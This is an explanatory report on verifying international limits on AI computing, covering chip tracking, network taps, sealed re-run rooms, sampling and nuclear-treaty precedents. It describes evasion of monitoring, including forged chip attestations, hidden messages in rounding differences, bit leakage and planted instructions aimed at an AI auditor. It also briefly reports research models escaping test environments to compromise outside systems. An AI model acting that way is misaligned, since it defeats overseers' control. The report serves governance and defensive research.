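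In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, questioned whether even the basic version was possible, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Newsroom America notes that Nvidia did not confirm this. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the association's objection to location checks, but it is little evidence of whether stronger features are feasible.

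The Act would still be an incomplete basis for a treaty with China. It covers chips sent to foreign countries, while 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 is in the United States. The AI Overwatch Act would also reduce the number of traceable American chips that China can buy legally, and Chinese-made chips would carry whatever features Beijing chose. Rehman says a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip could help with a later treaty, but the March text makes this provision optional.

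Beijing already distrusts American tracking features. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after US lawmakers called for location tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. When Congress moved to include the three bills in the defense package a year later, Beijing denounced the wider set of curbs as a threat to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). China has good reason to refuse a license that Washington alone could withhold. It might accept one that required both countries' signatures or one each country issued for its own chips, but both sides would first have to examine the design.

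### Why a state is harder to stop than a cloud customer

Companies developed confidential computing mainly to protect a customer's data from other customers and from the cloud provider's software. Most attackers in that setting can only send commands over a network. A state that owns a chip can open the case, attach instruments to the circuits, vary the voltage, practice on as many spare chips as it likes, and keep what it learns secret.

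Experiments in 2025 showed that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat its processor's protections. Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory, to defeat protections in Intel and AMD server processors. TEE.fail, a later attack by a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, worked on newer memory and cost less than $1,000. The team recovered attestation keys and used them to forge statements that passed as genuine. Because Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the server's main processor as well as the AI chip, the team could also use the stolen keys to run AI work without the protection it appeared to have. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like these outside what their products are meant to resist.

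These results are strong evidence against relying on today's products alone to verify a treaty. If university researchers can forge an attestation for under $1,000, a government certainly can. The results are weaker evidence against designs such as FlexHEG, which would surround the circuits with a tamper-detecting enclosure. However, nobody can know how well such an enclosure works until skilled attackers have tried to defeat it.

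A flaw in shared firmware could let an attacker compromise every chip of one model at once. If the attacker has to extract each chip's key separately, the work grows with the number of chips, but perhaps not enough to stop a government. Suppose each of the 13,000 chips needed for a 10^26 FLOP run takes a technician half a day. A hundred technicians could finish in 65 working days. Designers can force attackers to work chip by chip by giving each chip an independent key. They can also make the enclosure hard to open without visible damage, so that an inspector who looks at a random sample has a good chance of noticing tampering. Inspection works only for chips the inspector can reach, so a verifier would also want checks that work even if the chip has been compromised.

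### AI's effect on cryptography and firmware

Attestations and licenses depend on digital signatures, and AI has become good at finding weaknesses in them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a way to halve the effective strength of HAWK's keys. For example, a key that would have taken 2^128 steps to break would take 2^64. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

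Nobody had deployed HAWK, so in this case AI prevented a bad choice. The timing would have been much worse if chips had already depended on HAWK. The code that checks signatures when a chip starts up is often in permanent memory so that an attacker can't change it, but then the manufacturer can't repair it either. A chip designed in 2027 might still be running in 2035, protected by its original signature scheme. Designers can reduce the risk by requiring signatures from two unrelated schemes, so that a forger has to break both.

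Most firmware can be updated to fix flaws. A company would want to install the fix, but a state planning to violate an arms control agreement would rather keep the flaw. Verifiers could reject attestations from chips with outdated firmware, but this would give the owner a plausible excuse for chips that stopped reporting. Disputes over updates will probably become more common as AI finds flaws faster.

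AI can also help engineers prove that firmware has no flaws of certain kinds. In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies every logical step from a description of the code to a statement such as "the secret key never leaves this part of memory". These proofs used to take years of work. The best-known example, finished in 2009, covered seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, and took around 20 person-years. AI has since made proof writing far faster. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, wrote in 11 days. Firmware proofs pose other difficulties, especially in deciding exactly what the code should guarantee, but they use the same kind of checking software.

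A correct firmware proof would remove whole classes of software attack, including ones no one has thought of yet. It would not have stopped Battering RAM or TEE.fail, because both exploited signals on the wires between chips. If AI makes firmware proofs routine, states will have to rely more on physical attacks, which take longer and can leave evidence. That would favor the verifier, but only for chips that ship with proven firmware or whose owners agree to install it.

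### How long it takes to replace the world's chips

Suppose engineers start in January 2027 on a feature that needs new hardware, take three years to design and test it, and from January 2030 manufacturers put it in every AI chip. Suppose also that chips last five years and that yearly output, measured in computing capacity, grows by a factor of *g* each year. The share of working capacity with the feature *t* years after its introduction, up to year five, is

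(1 − *g*^−*t*) / (1 − *g*^−5).

The table gives the dates for three growth rates. The fastest is close to the recent rate.

| Yearly growth in output | Half of capacity | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | September 2030 | June 2032 | April 2034 |
| 1.5-fold | May 2031 | October 2033 | November 2034 |
| None | July 2032 | July 2034 | December 2034 |

A one-year delay moves every date back by one year. Fast growth helps at first because new chips quickly outnumber old ones, but it makes much less difference to the last few percent, which have to wear out.

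The last few percent of capacity without the feature matter most under a fixed compute threshold. The world has about 50 million H100-equivalents today. If all new chips had the feature from now on and capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, 98% of working capacity would have it after four years. But 61% of today's capacity would still be running, because most of today's chips are new. That would leave about 30 million H100-equivalents without the feature, enough for about 950 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. If manufacturers introduced the feature a year from now instead, 76 million would lack it four years after introduction, enough for about 2,400 runs. Owners may also keep chips for longer than five years, and a state planning a violation would have good reason to store old ones.

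Features that work on existing hardware avoid most of this wait. If every chip Nvidia has sold since the start of 2026 supports attestation, 90% of its working capacity will support it by about mid-2028 at the same growth rate. Weak checks on Nvidia's chips could be widespread within two years, but stronger ones would take until the early or mid-2030s unless engineers can add them to chips already in use. The Chip Security Act might not speed up the stronger checks. If the Commerce Department took all the time the March text allows, stronger features would first appear at the end of 2030, and even with 2.5-fold growth they would not cover 90% of exported capacity until mid-2033.

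## Monitoring equipment added to existing data centers

Rival states may not have to wait for safer chips, because they could use separate equipment to check what existing chips are doing. In June, MIRI published a detailed plan for this as a working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026). The plan assumes the hardest case, in which the data center's operator is a government working with all its domestic companies, and the verifier is a rival government that would like to steal the operator's models and data.

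Under the plan, each side would rely on its own computers, and the two would share only parts with no computing ability, such as glass fibers that split a beam of light. Either side could examine those parts under a microscope. The plan therefore does not require a chip that both sides trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

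### From network traffic to a verdict

The plan starts by enclosing a group of AI servers, perhaps a few hundred chips, so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables. On each cable, a splitter sends a copy of the traffic to a network tap, a device that turns each batch of data into a short string called a hash. Changing one bit of the data changes the hash completely, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The tap sends only hashes to the verifier, and the operator keeps the data. The operator can't invent a different history later, because the invented data would not match the hashes, but the verifier can't tell from the hashes what the data meant.

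*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes safeguards for an operator who worries that a tap built by a rival sends out more than hashes. The operator gets a copy of everything the tap sends and recalculates the hashes itself. The operator's equipment also retransmits the signal with different timing, which erases any message hidden in the light pulses. The verifier uses another splitter to confirm that the hashes came through unchanged.

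Network taps are an established technology. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic in Frankfurt. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimated that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, or under $4 million for a one-gigawatt site costing $38 billion. Taps on the much busier links inside the data center would cost 0.2% to 1.5%, or $76 million to $570 million, and could probably record only a random sample of the traffic.

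Next, the operator declares what the traffic was. It might say that one range of hashes covers the answer to a customer's question and another covers a file download. A confidential version lists the model, software and settings behind each job. The declaration gives the verifier specific claims to test, though it doesn't prove them.

The verifier then picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to bring the matching data to a sealed room inside the data center. If the operator can't produce data that matches, it fails the check. Otherwise, computers supplied separately by the operator, the verifier and a third party repeat the declared computation in the room. A party can use fast AI chips it does not trust by giving them the inputs but not the operator's declared result, so a sabotaged chip can't copy that result. A small, simple computer makes the comparison. A match is good evidence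 that the declared model produced the recorded output. Software in the room can also check whether the model was on an approved list.

All the parties' computers must agree on a result before it leaves the room. The result is normally either confirmation that the sampled hashes passed or a list of the ones that look suspicious. The model, code and customer data stay inside. A party could still leak a small amount of information by rigging its computer to disagree, which would send out one bit each time. The parties would have to settle in advance how many disagreements to tolerate.

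### How many checks are enough

Repeating all the work would take a second data center, but a random sample can be small. Suppose an operator has falsely declared 1% of its work units, which might be individual answers from a model, and the verifier checks *n* of them. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on an honest unit, so the chance of catching at least one false unit is

1 − 0.99^*n*,

or about 95% for 300 checks.

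| Units checked | Chance of catching 1% cheating | Chance of catching 0.1% cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

These figures are the same for large and small data centers. But a treaty would limit training runs of a certain size, and such a run makes up a shrinking share of the world's computing. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP now takes about 0.06% of that computing. If a violator hid one among declared work, verifiers would need around 4,700 checks worldwide for a 95% chance of catching a false unit. If better software cut the run to 120 chips, they would need about 1.25 million. Sampling therefore requires more checks as violations get smaller, though it may still be practical, since Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of jobs a day.

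The formula assumes that the verifier picks at random from a complete record and that every check of a false unit exposes it. Sampling cannot find work that was never recorded. The formula also fails if the operator can predict which units the verifier will pick, or if some false units pass. If half of them pass, 300 checks catch 1% cheating only 78% of the time. Baker and colleagues consider this an open problem for training, because an operator might be able to invent results that survive a partial re-run without having done the work. The units also need to be of similar size. If one unit is a short answer and another is a week of training, the verifier will nearly always miss the training.

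### Problems that remain

Repeating a computation does not always give the same result. Chips round each sum, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In one common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. The order can depend on how many requests a server processes together. A verifier that repeats the computation therefore has to accept small differences, or honest operators will fail the check, but an operator could hide messages in those differences.

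Cankaya proposes that the operator log everything that affects the order, including the type of chip, the software and how the chips divide the work. Only the batch size changes during normal inference, and recording it takes a single number. Cankaya has written a program that reproduces the results of a small open model exactly, but it is a proof of concept and has not been optimized for speed. Other researchers accept some difference between the original and reproduced results and measure how much information it could hide. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* explains that the better an approved computation predicts each token of output, the less room there is to smuggle out the results of other work.

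The plan also suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can run inference by themselves, and most of what has to cross the boundary is text and files. A large training run connects thousands of chips, so the verifier would have to enclose the whole cluster or tap its busiest internal links. This is a serious gap, because most proposed agreements would limit training. Monitoring inference can still help by showing that chips declared for inference are doing nothing else. A more speculative possibility is that low-communication training might make checks easier, since a verifier could repeat one site's work between two exchanges instead of re-running the whole cluster.

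An operator could run undeclared work on monitored chips and try to smuggle out the results by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers have a much better chance of keeping such leaks below a few kilobits a second than of eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, a model with 400 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take about 200 years to send, but a 1,000-word answer would take less than a minute. The limit would therefore stop an operator from extracting a secretly trained model this way, but not from getting answers to a few important questions. Guards would also have to prevent people from carrying out hard drives.

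False alarms could damage an agreement even if they were rare. If technical faults cause one in 10,000 checks to fail at an honest site, a site with 300 checks a day will have about 11 false alarms a year. A cheater could also claim that a technical fault caused its failed check. Cankaya wants the parties to find the common faults through testing and agree on how to investigate the rest, but doesn't detail the investigation procedure.

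### How soon the equipment could be ready

The most optimistic timeline comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought a crash program could cover a few key data centers in about a year, and that a stronger system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense work. Monitoring devices separate from the chips might take only several months to design, build and deploy.

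Harack and colleagues tried to make pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms might improve rapidly, that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. None of these assumptions addressed how long the engineering would take. The plan relied on things that did not yet exist, including hardware for recording network traffic and a neutral data center that rivals would build and guard together. The researchers conceded that building such a data center might not be possible. Cankaya's sealed rooms could avoid the need for one, but each room would add another place from which secrets might leak.

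Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and considered projects in which states determined to hide violations use thousands of AI chips for several months. They describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could provide its own evidence of a violation, so a cheater would have to get past all of them. But they expect that cheaters could probably defeat the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers solve a long list of problems, and they give no date for this. For example, researchers have to build trusted clusters for repeating work and learn to predict how much power a declared job should use. In early 2025, there was little or no work on most of these problems.

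Baker and colleagues also warn that outside equipment can only infer what a chip is doing, so there will always be a margin of error. They think it is best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of undeclared computing matters less. Delay therefore makes the equipment less useful, because a violator could do more in 2030 than in 2027 with undeclared computing that fits within the same margin.

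Researchers have since begun to build small pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a system the engineering firm is building to rerun work, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment, and publishes the results, including failures. These tests should be informative, but a rack holds only a few dozen chips. Cankaya also lists parts that nobody had built by June 2026, such as a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic using fixed circuits rather than software.

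Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. They let an operator prove that it ran a computation correctly without showing anyone the data. Harack and colleagues considered these proofs impractical at scale in 2025, but proving only a sample of computations makes the workload more manageable. One published method takes about 13 minutes on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's inference at a site with 200,000 chips broke the rules. However, frontier models are much larger, and current proofs don't exactly reproduce the rounding on AI chips.

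If governments began a serious program in January 2027 and the Oxford estimates are right, a few key sites could have working equipment by early 2028 and many more by 2030. Strong security features in new chips would probably take several years longer to spread widely. But the effort so far has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for related hardware research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025. Even the higher two-year total would buy fewer than 500 H100s at $30,000 each. The Oxford timelines are therefore better read as estimates of what governments could achieve if they tried than as a forecast.

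### Inspectors in place of equipment

Physical access can replace some of the missing technology. Besides counting chips, inspectors can trace cables and check that a building matches its declared plans. Harack and colleagues think such visits would reveal little, because someone walking through a data center sees the layout and the equipment but not the models or data. Frequent full inspections of millions of chips would take too many people, so Harack and colleagues would have inspectors check each site thoroughly once, return after repairs or when the verifier had doubts, and make some random visits. Cameras and seals could cover the time between visits.

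Access to a data center is most useful for verifying compliance with simple rules. For example, inspectors could confirm that a data center has shut down by disconnecting the power, sealing the doors and leaving cameras behind. Confirming that a data center runs only approved models requires someone to examine the computations it performs.

Until automated checks are ready, human experts could inspect code and data in a tightly controlled facility and report only whether the operator had complied. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code under similar controls. This would put secrets at much greater risk than a walk through the building, because the experts would remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues suggest banning these experts from working for any state or leading AI company for several years. For the most sensitive cases, they consider making experts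 live in isolation for years, though they admit this would rarely be workable. Experts also can't read an entire training dataset, so for large jobs they would still depend on software.

Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start quickly too. Many people work on a frontier model (OpenAI credited 287 for GPT-4), and any of them might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues propose limiting interview questions to an agreed list to protect other secrets. They are unsure how well these methods would work, because a government could restrict a secret project to a small group of loyal staff.

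With better equipment, fewer people would need to see sensitive material, but some access would still be necessary. Cankaya's plan depends on cameras, sensors or guards to watch who enters, which devices they touch and whether anyone has bypassed a tap. A state that refuses foreign inspectors would probably refuse this equipment too. Military sites are likely to be the hardest case. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centers away from advanced weapons and other sensitive assets, so that inspectors can visit the data centers without seeing those assets.

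### Data centers that nobody has declared

Taps, sealed rooms and inspectors can monitor only the sites a verifier knows about. A reader of the online forum version of Cankaya's plan objected that a government could build a secret data center. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but left it outside the plan, and thought the solutions would be more political than technical.

Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will usually choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose monitoring equipment would expose 95% of violations at declared sites, while satellites, informants and other methods would expose 30% of those at secret sites. A sensible violator would use a secret site, so the chance of detection would be 30%, even if the equipment could expose 99% of violations at declared sites.

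Good monitoring at declared sites forces a violator to find unmonitored chips, so its value depends heavily on how many such chips remain.

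## AI as a tool for hiding and for detecting violations

AI could improve the chances of finding an undeclared data center, because it can examine far more evidence than human analysts. A violator could also use AI to forge records or run a secret project with fewer people. Inspectors have so far tried AI mainly at sites they already monitor, so there is little public evidence about whether it would help inspectors or violators more at a hidden site.

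### What AI can search

To find data centers in satellite images, analysts first mark the cooling units, generators and substations at known sites, and a model learns the visual patterns these sites share. The model then scores every building in a new set of images, and a person reviews the highest-scoring ones. Given images from several dates, it can also flag new construction.

An AI model can search trade records and connect companies that share an address or appear under several spellings. Epoch AI compared export and import records for servers going from Malaysia to China, and a model can make the same kind of comparison every month for every pair of countries. It can also search power records for buildings that draw nearly the same power day and night, as data centers often do. At declared sites, it can read every log entry and pick out those that don't fit the operator's account of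 its work.

### Results from nuclear monitoring

AI is already reducing the work of reviewing surveillance footage. In 2021 the IAEA, the agency that inspects nuclear sites worldwide, maintained over 1,300 round-the-clock cameras. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, now use software that marks the periods when something relevant may have happened. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the software cut the number of events needing close review from 700 in six months to 11.

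*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) explains that each camera needs its own model because nuclear sites differ so much. A general vision model converts each picture into a list of numbers, and a small classifier uses those numbers to detect relevant activity. Inspectors train the classifier by labeling examples.

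The 98% figure does not measure accuracy, since software that discarded every event would score 100%. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still finds everything that matters, but it gives no rate for missed events or false alarms. Reviewers are also less likely to notice a model's mistakes when they are rare.

In 2013, Arora, Russell and Sudderth reported that their program NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer seismic events than the automatic system then in use on the nuclear test-ban treaty's sensor network. The program looks for the set of events that best explains the signals from all the stations together. Seismologists can test such programs on thousands of recorded earthquakes. Programs for detecting secret AI data centers would be harder to test because there is no comparable collection of known cases.

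Newer tools are more flexible but less tested. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets analysts search surveillance images by typing what they want to find. The audience at a training exercise liked a demonstration of it, but their reaction is weak evidence of how often it would miss something. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a January 2025 workshop, found that AI was already making review of footage and public information more efficient. It also concluded that AI could not replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state's compliance.

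### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings large enough to hide a data center, and five of them do. A model flags 95% of the secret sites and wrongly flags 2% of the other buildings. It will flag

5 × 0.95 = 4.75 secret sites and 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200 innocent ones,

so only about 2% of its alerts will be real.

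Further tests, perhaps of power or trade records, can narrow the list. The table assumes that each is as accurate as the first test and that errors are independent across tests.

| Tests that must all flag a building | Secret sites flagged | Innocent buildings flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 200 | 2% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 53% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 98% |

Weaker signals can add up in the same way. If each signal is three times as common at secret sites as elsewhere, a building needs seven unrelated signals before it is more likely than not to be a secret site.

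In practice, the signs are often related. A cold store has large cooling units, a substation and steady power use, so it may fail every test for the same reason. If half the innocent buildings that fail the first test also fail the second, about 100 remain on the list and only 4% of the alerts are real.

Inspectors then have to look inside the flagged buildings. At New START's limit of 18 inspections a year, visiting all 205 would take more than 11 years. Using two unrelated tests would leave only eight or nine buildings, which inspectors could visit in six months. AI therefore makes inspections more useful, but they are still necessary. Uppsala University researchers reach a similar conclusion from past treaties. They recommend relying mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

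The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes checking compliance with nuclear limits without on-site visits, using remote sensing that both sides agree to support. This approach is more promising for missile silos, which are distinctive and stay in one place, than for a few thousand chips in an ordinary building.

False alarms can also help a cheater. In a comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the forum version of Cankaya's plan for monitoring data centers, a reader warned that if AI inspectors made frequent errors, the verifier would learn to discount their alerts. The verifier could then ignore an alarm set off by a real violation.

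### Forged evidence and smaller secret projects

AI can already produce convincing images, video, audio and documents, and the IAEA workshop report warns of disinformation on an unprecedented scale. But there seems to be no public case of a state using such material to deceive arms inspectors. Forging one record is easier than making it agree with records that other people hold. A false electricity bill has to match the power company's meter readings, and a false picture of an empty field cannot replace one taken by a rival's satellite. Forgery therefore mainly threatens evidence that the inspected state supplies. Convincing fakes could also let a guilty government dismiss a genuine photograph as fake.

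The idea that AI could help plan a deception is more speculative. A model that can find contradictions in a long report could presumably find them in a cover story, but how much this would help an experienced intelligence service is unclear. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers whether published work on verification could help violators and judges the risk small.

A bigger concern is that AI could reduce the number of people who know about a secret project. There is good evidence that AI lets small teams do more, such as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It is unknown whether a government could run a secret frontier project with a similarly small staff.

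A simple formula shows why staff numbers matter. If each of *n* insiders independently has a chance *p* of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a secret project has 287 insiders, the number of people OpenAI credited for GPT-4, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of exposure that year is 94%. With 30 insiders the chance falls to 26%, and with ten it is under 10%. Rewards and protection for whistleblowers would have to raise each person's chance of reporting from 1% to about 9% to bring the chance of exposure back to 94% with 30 insiders.

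The real effect could be larger, because a government that needs only 30 people can choose the most loyal. But AI is replacing programmers faster than electricians, so the project still needs people to install the chips, connect the power and repair the cooling, especially if it is spread over many sites. Each remaining researcher may also have access to more of the project's files, so a single defector could reveal more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible ways to check restrictions on AI research. Besides whistleblowers, these include search warrants and reviews of training code, though some of the 28 are not ready to use.

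### An AI inspector that releases only a verdict

Unlike a human expert, an AI inspector could read secret code, report only whether the code complied with the rules, and then be erased. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rival states might jointly build an "evaluations bot" that could run repeated experiments on a model's weights and even train the model further, which neither state would let the other's staff do. According to *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), a model can serve as a neutral third party only if it keeps no memory between uses, strict controls govern what it receives and releases, and both sides have reason to trust it.

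*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which the owner of private code lets an AI auditor read the files and a verifier sends the auditor questions. The auditor may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits of information. Forty questions can therefore reveal at most 80 bits, far too few to copy the code. The auditor also checks each file against a fingerprint that the owner supplied at the start, which prevents the owner from changing files during the audit.

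Rowstron tried the system on 21 computer science papers with public code, treating the code as if it were private. For each paper, the system was asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the results came from that code. It answered yes to 37 of the 42 questions, and Rowstron judged that the other five answers also seemed correct. When Rowstron paired each set of code with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system answered no all 42 times. It also found that an early version of Rowstron's own code lacked the limit on questions that the draft paper described.

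The system was less reliable on questions that required more judgment. Three other questions were only about the code, such as whether it seemed complete, so switching the paper should not have changed the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. The system also rated one project complete when another AI tool, with full access to the code, found that the source files were empty. A treaty inspector's job would be harder than matching papers to code, because a violator would be trying to hide a small but important difference.

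Rowstron's prototype did not test whether the secrets would stay safe, because it simulated the secure hardware and sent the code to an outside Google model for analysis. The owner could also plant instructions in the files to influence the auditor. Rowstron's main defense against this is a signed record that could later prove the attempt, for example in court, but between rival states no court could force the owner to open that record.

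Two parties have already used real secure hardware for a simpler test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind let an outside institute test one of its smaller Gemini models without either side seeing the other's secrets. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides approved the code before the encrypted weights and questions entered a protected area on Google's computers, and only the institute could decrypt and grade the answers. Both parties wanted this test to work, whereas a hostile state that owned the machines could attack the hardware directly.

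Nuclear researchers have usually tried to make trusted devices simpler. An information barrier measures a warhead and limits what the inspector learns, ideally to whether the warhead matches a reference. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes one with no digital logic or software in the signal path, so there is no code there in which to hide a secret function. A large AI model is far more complex, and nobody can yet rule out a hidden loyalty by examining its parameters. Rivals also rarely use neutral inspectors. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 bilateral verification mechanisms.

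States could avoid trusting one shared model if each brought its own AI inspector into a sealed room like the one in Cankaya's plan. That room releases a result only when both sides' computers agree. Deliberate disagreements could still leak a little information. Schroeder de Witt (2026) warns in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting the number of leaked bits does not necessarily limit the harm, because one well-chosen bit can reveal the most damaging fact.

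### Whether better analysis could make agreement harder

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that better monitoring could make a deal less likely. He considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare all training runs above a threshold. The data that shows compliance can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, where a country is short of chips and which sites do military work. Better AI can extract more of these secrets from the same data, and a state must also worry about what future AI will find in stored records.

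Daley expects this to create a feedback loop. A state that fears exposure provides less data, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, as they did in the nuclear test-ban talks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the state's fear of exposure.

This tradeoff between transparency and security is older than AI, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that its severity varies between agreements. A rough way to see when better AI makes it worse is

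secrets exposed = data shared × secrets learned from each unit of data.

Suppose better AI lets a verifier reach the same confidence with half as much data, but learn three times as much from each unit. Exposure then rises by 50%. If the verifier instead needs only a tenth as much data, exposure falls by 70%. Daley's loop therefore depends on spying improving faster than the need for data falls, and nobody has measured either rate.

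Privacy-preserving designs try to limit what information leaves the inspected site. If a sealed room releases only a verdict, the verifier's AI has little to analyze, however good it becomes. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Such designs need what Daley calls "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can separate proof of compliance from everything else and check what was collected. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes a similar approach for commercial AI services, with a log that lets users inspect each disclosure of their information.

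Filterability has some experimental support. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but cautions that the work does not show whether a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. Even a perfect filter would not stop intelligence agencies from combining the verdicts with satellite images and other sources.

That last problem may weaken Daley's argument as well as support it, because a rival's AI will analyze satellite images, job advertisements and trade records whether or not there is an agreement. If it can already estimate a site's capacity from these sources, declaring that capacity reveals little. Daley's loop is most likely to be a problem for information that outsiders can't get otherwise, such as training methods and the purpose of military computing. A registry of chips and sites should be easier to accept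 than access to logs, though it would also prove less.

### Which side has the advantage

A violator knows far more about its own project than anyone else does. Holz gives a civilian example in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had gone beyond their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz writes that outsiders had no way to discover or verify what had happened. A verifier's advantage is that it can compare thousands of sites and use records the violator does not control.

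The violator also chooses when to begin and can prepare for publicly known detection methods. But it cannot change images and records that others have already stored, so a disguise that works in 2028 also has to withstand analysis by the AI of 2032. Honest states worry about sharing data for the same reason. Late discovery could still bring punishment, although by then the violator would have had years to use and copy the model.

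A verifier can search for a secret project every month and needs to find it only once. If each monthly search has an independent 10% chance of finding a site, the chance of finding it within a year is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. That may deter a government with a lot to lose. But if there are five secret sites, the chance of finding all of them within the year is only 19%, and one missed site may be enough to train a dangerous model.

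## What happened to verification in nuclear and chemical arms control

Governments have worked on ways to verify weapons agreements since the late 1950s, and in that time monitoring tools have caught up with violators in some areas and fallen behind in others. Instruments for detecting nuclear tests became much more sensitive, while a useful test explosion stayed about the same size. But uranium enrichment plants shrank until analysts could no longer count on satellites to find them.

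### The smallest nuclear test that outsiders could detect

A nuclear test in the air or at sea spreads radioactive debris, but a well-buried one may leave only seismic waves, which look much like those from an earthquake. Seismologists therefore have to detect the waves and then determine whether an explosion caused them. They measure an explosion's size in kilotons, each equal to the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

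Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to monitor a test ban. They had data from only one fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the estimates that followed. Western delegates thought existing instruments could identify 90% of explosions of 20 kilotons or more. The conference recommended a network of about 170 stations, which would lower this threshold to 5 kilotons. Some events of that size would remain unexplained and require on-site inspection. The Soviet side expected about 20 such events a year and the American side about 100.

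These hopes faded within months. After more underground tests in Nevada, American negotiators said in January 1959 that the planned network could monitor tests only down to about 20 kilotons, no better than existing instruments. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. In theory, this technique, called decoupling, could weaken the seismic signal 300-fold, so a 300-kiloton test would look like a 1-kiloton one.

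Later that year, Soviet and American scientists met again and interpreted the same measurements in opposite ways, as Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes. They disagreed about which readings to trust, and so about how a test's yield *Y*, in kilotons, relates to its seismic magnitude *M*:

American version: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

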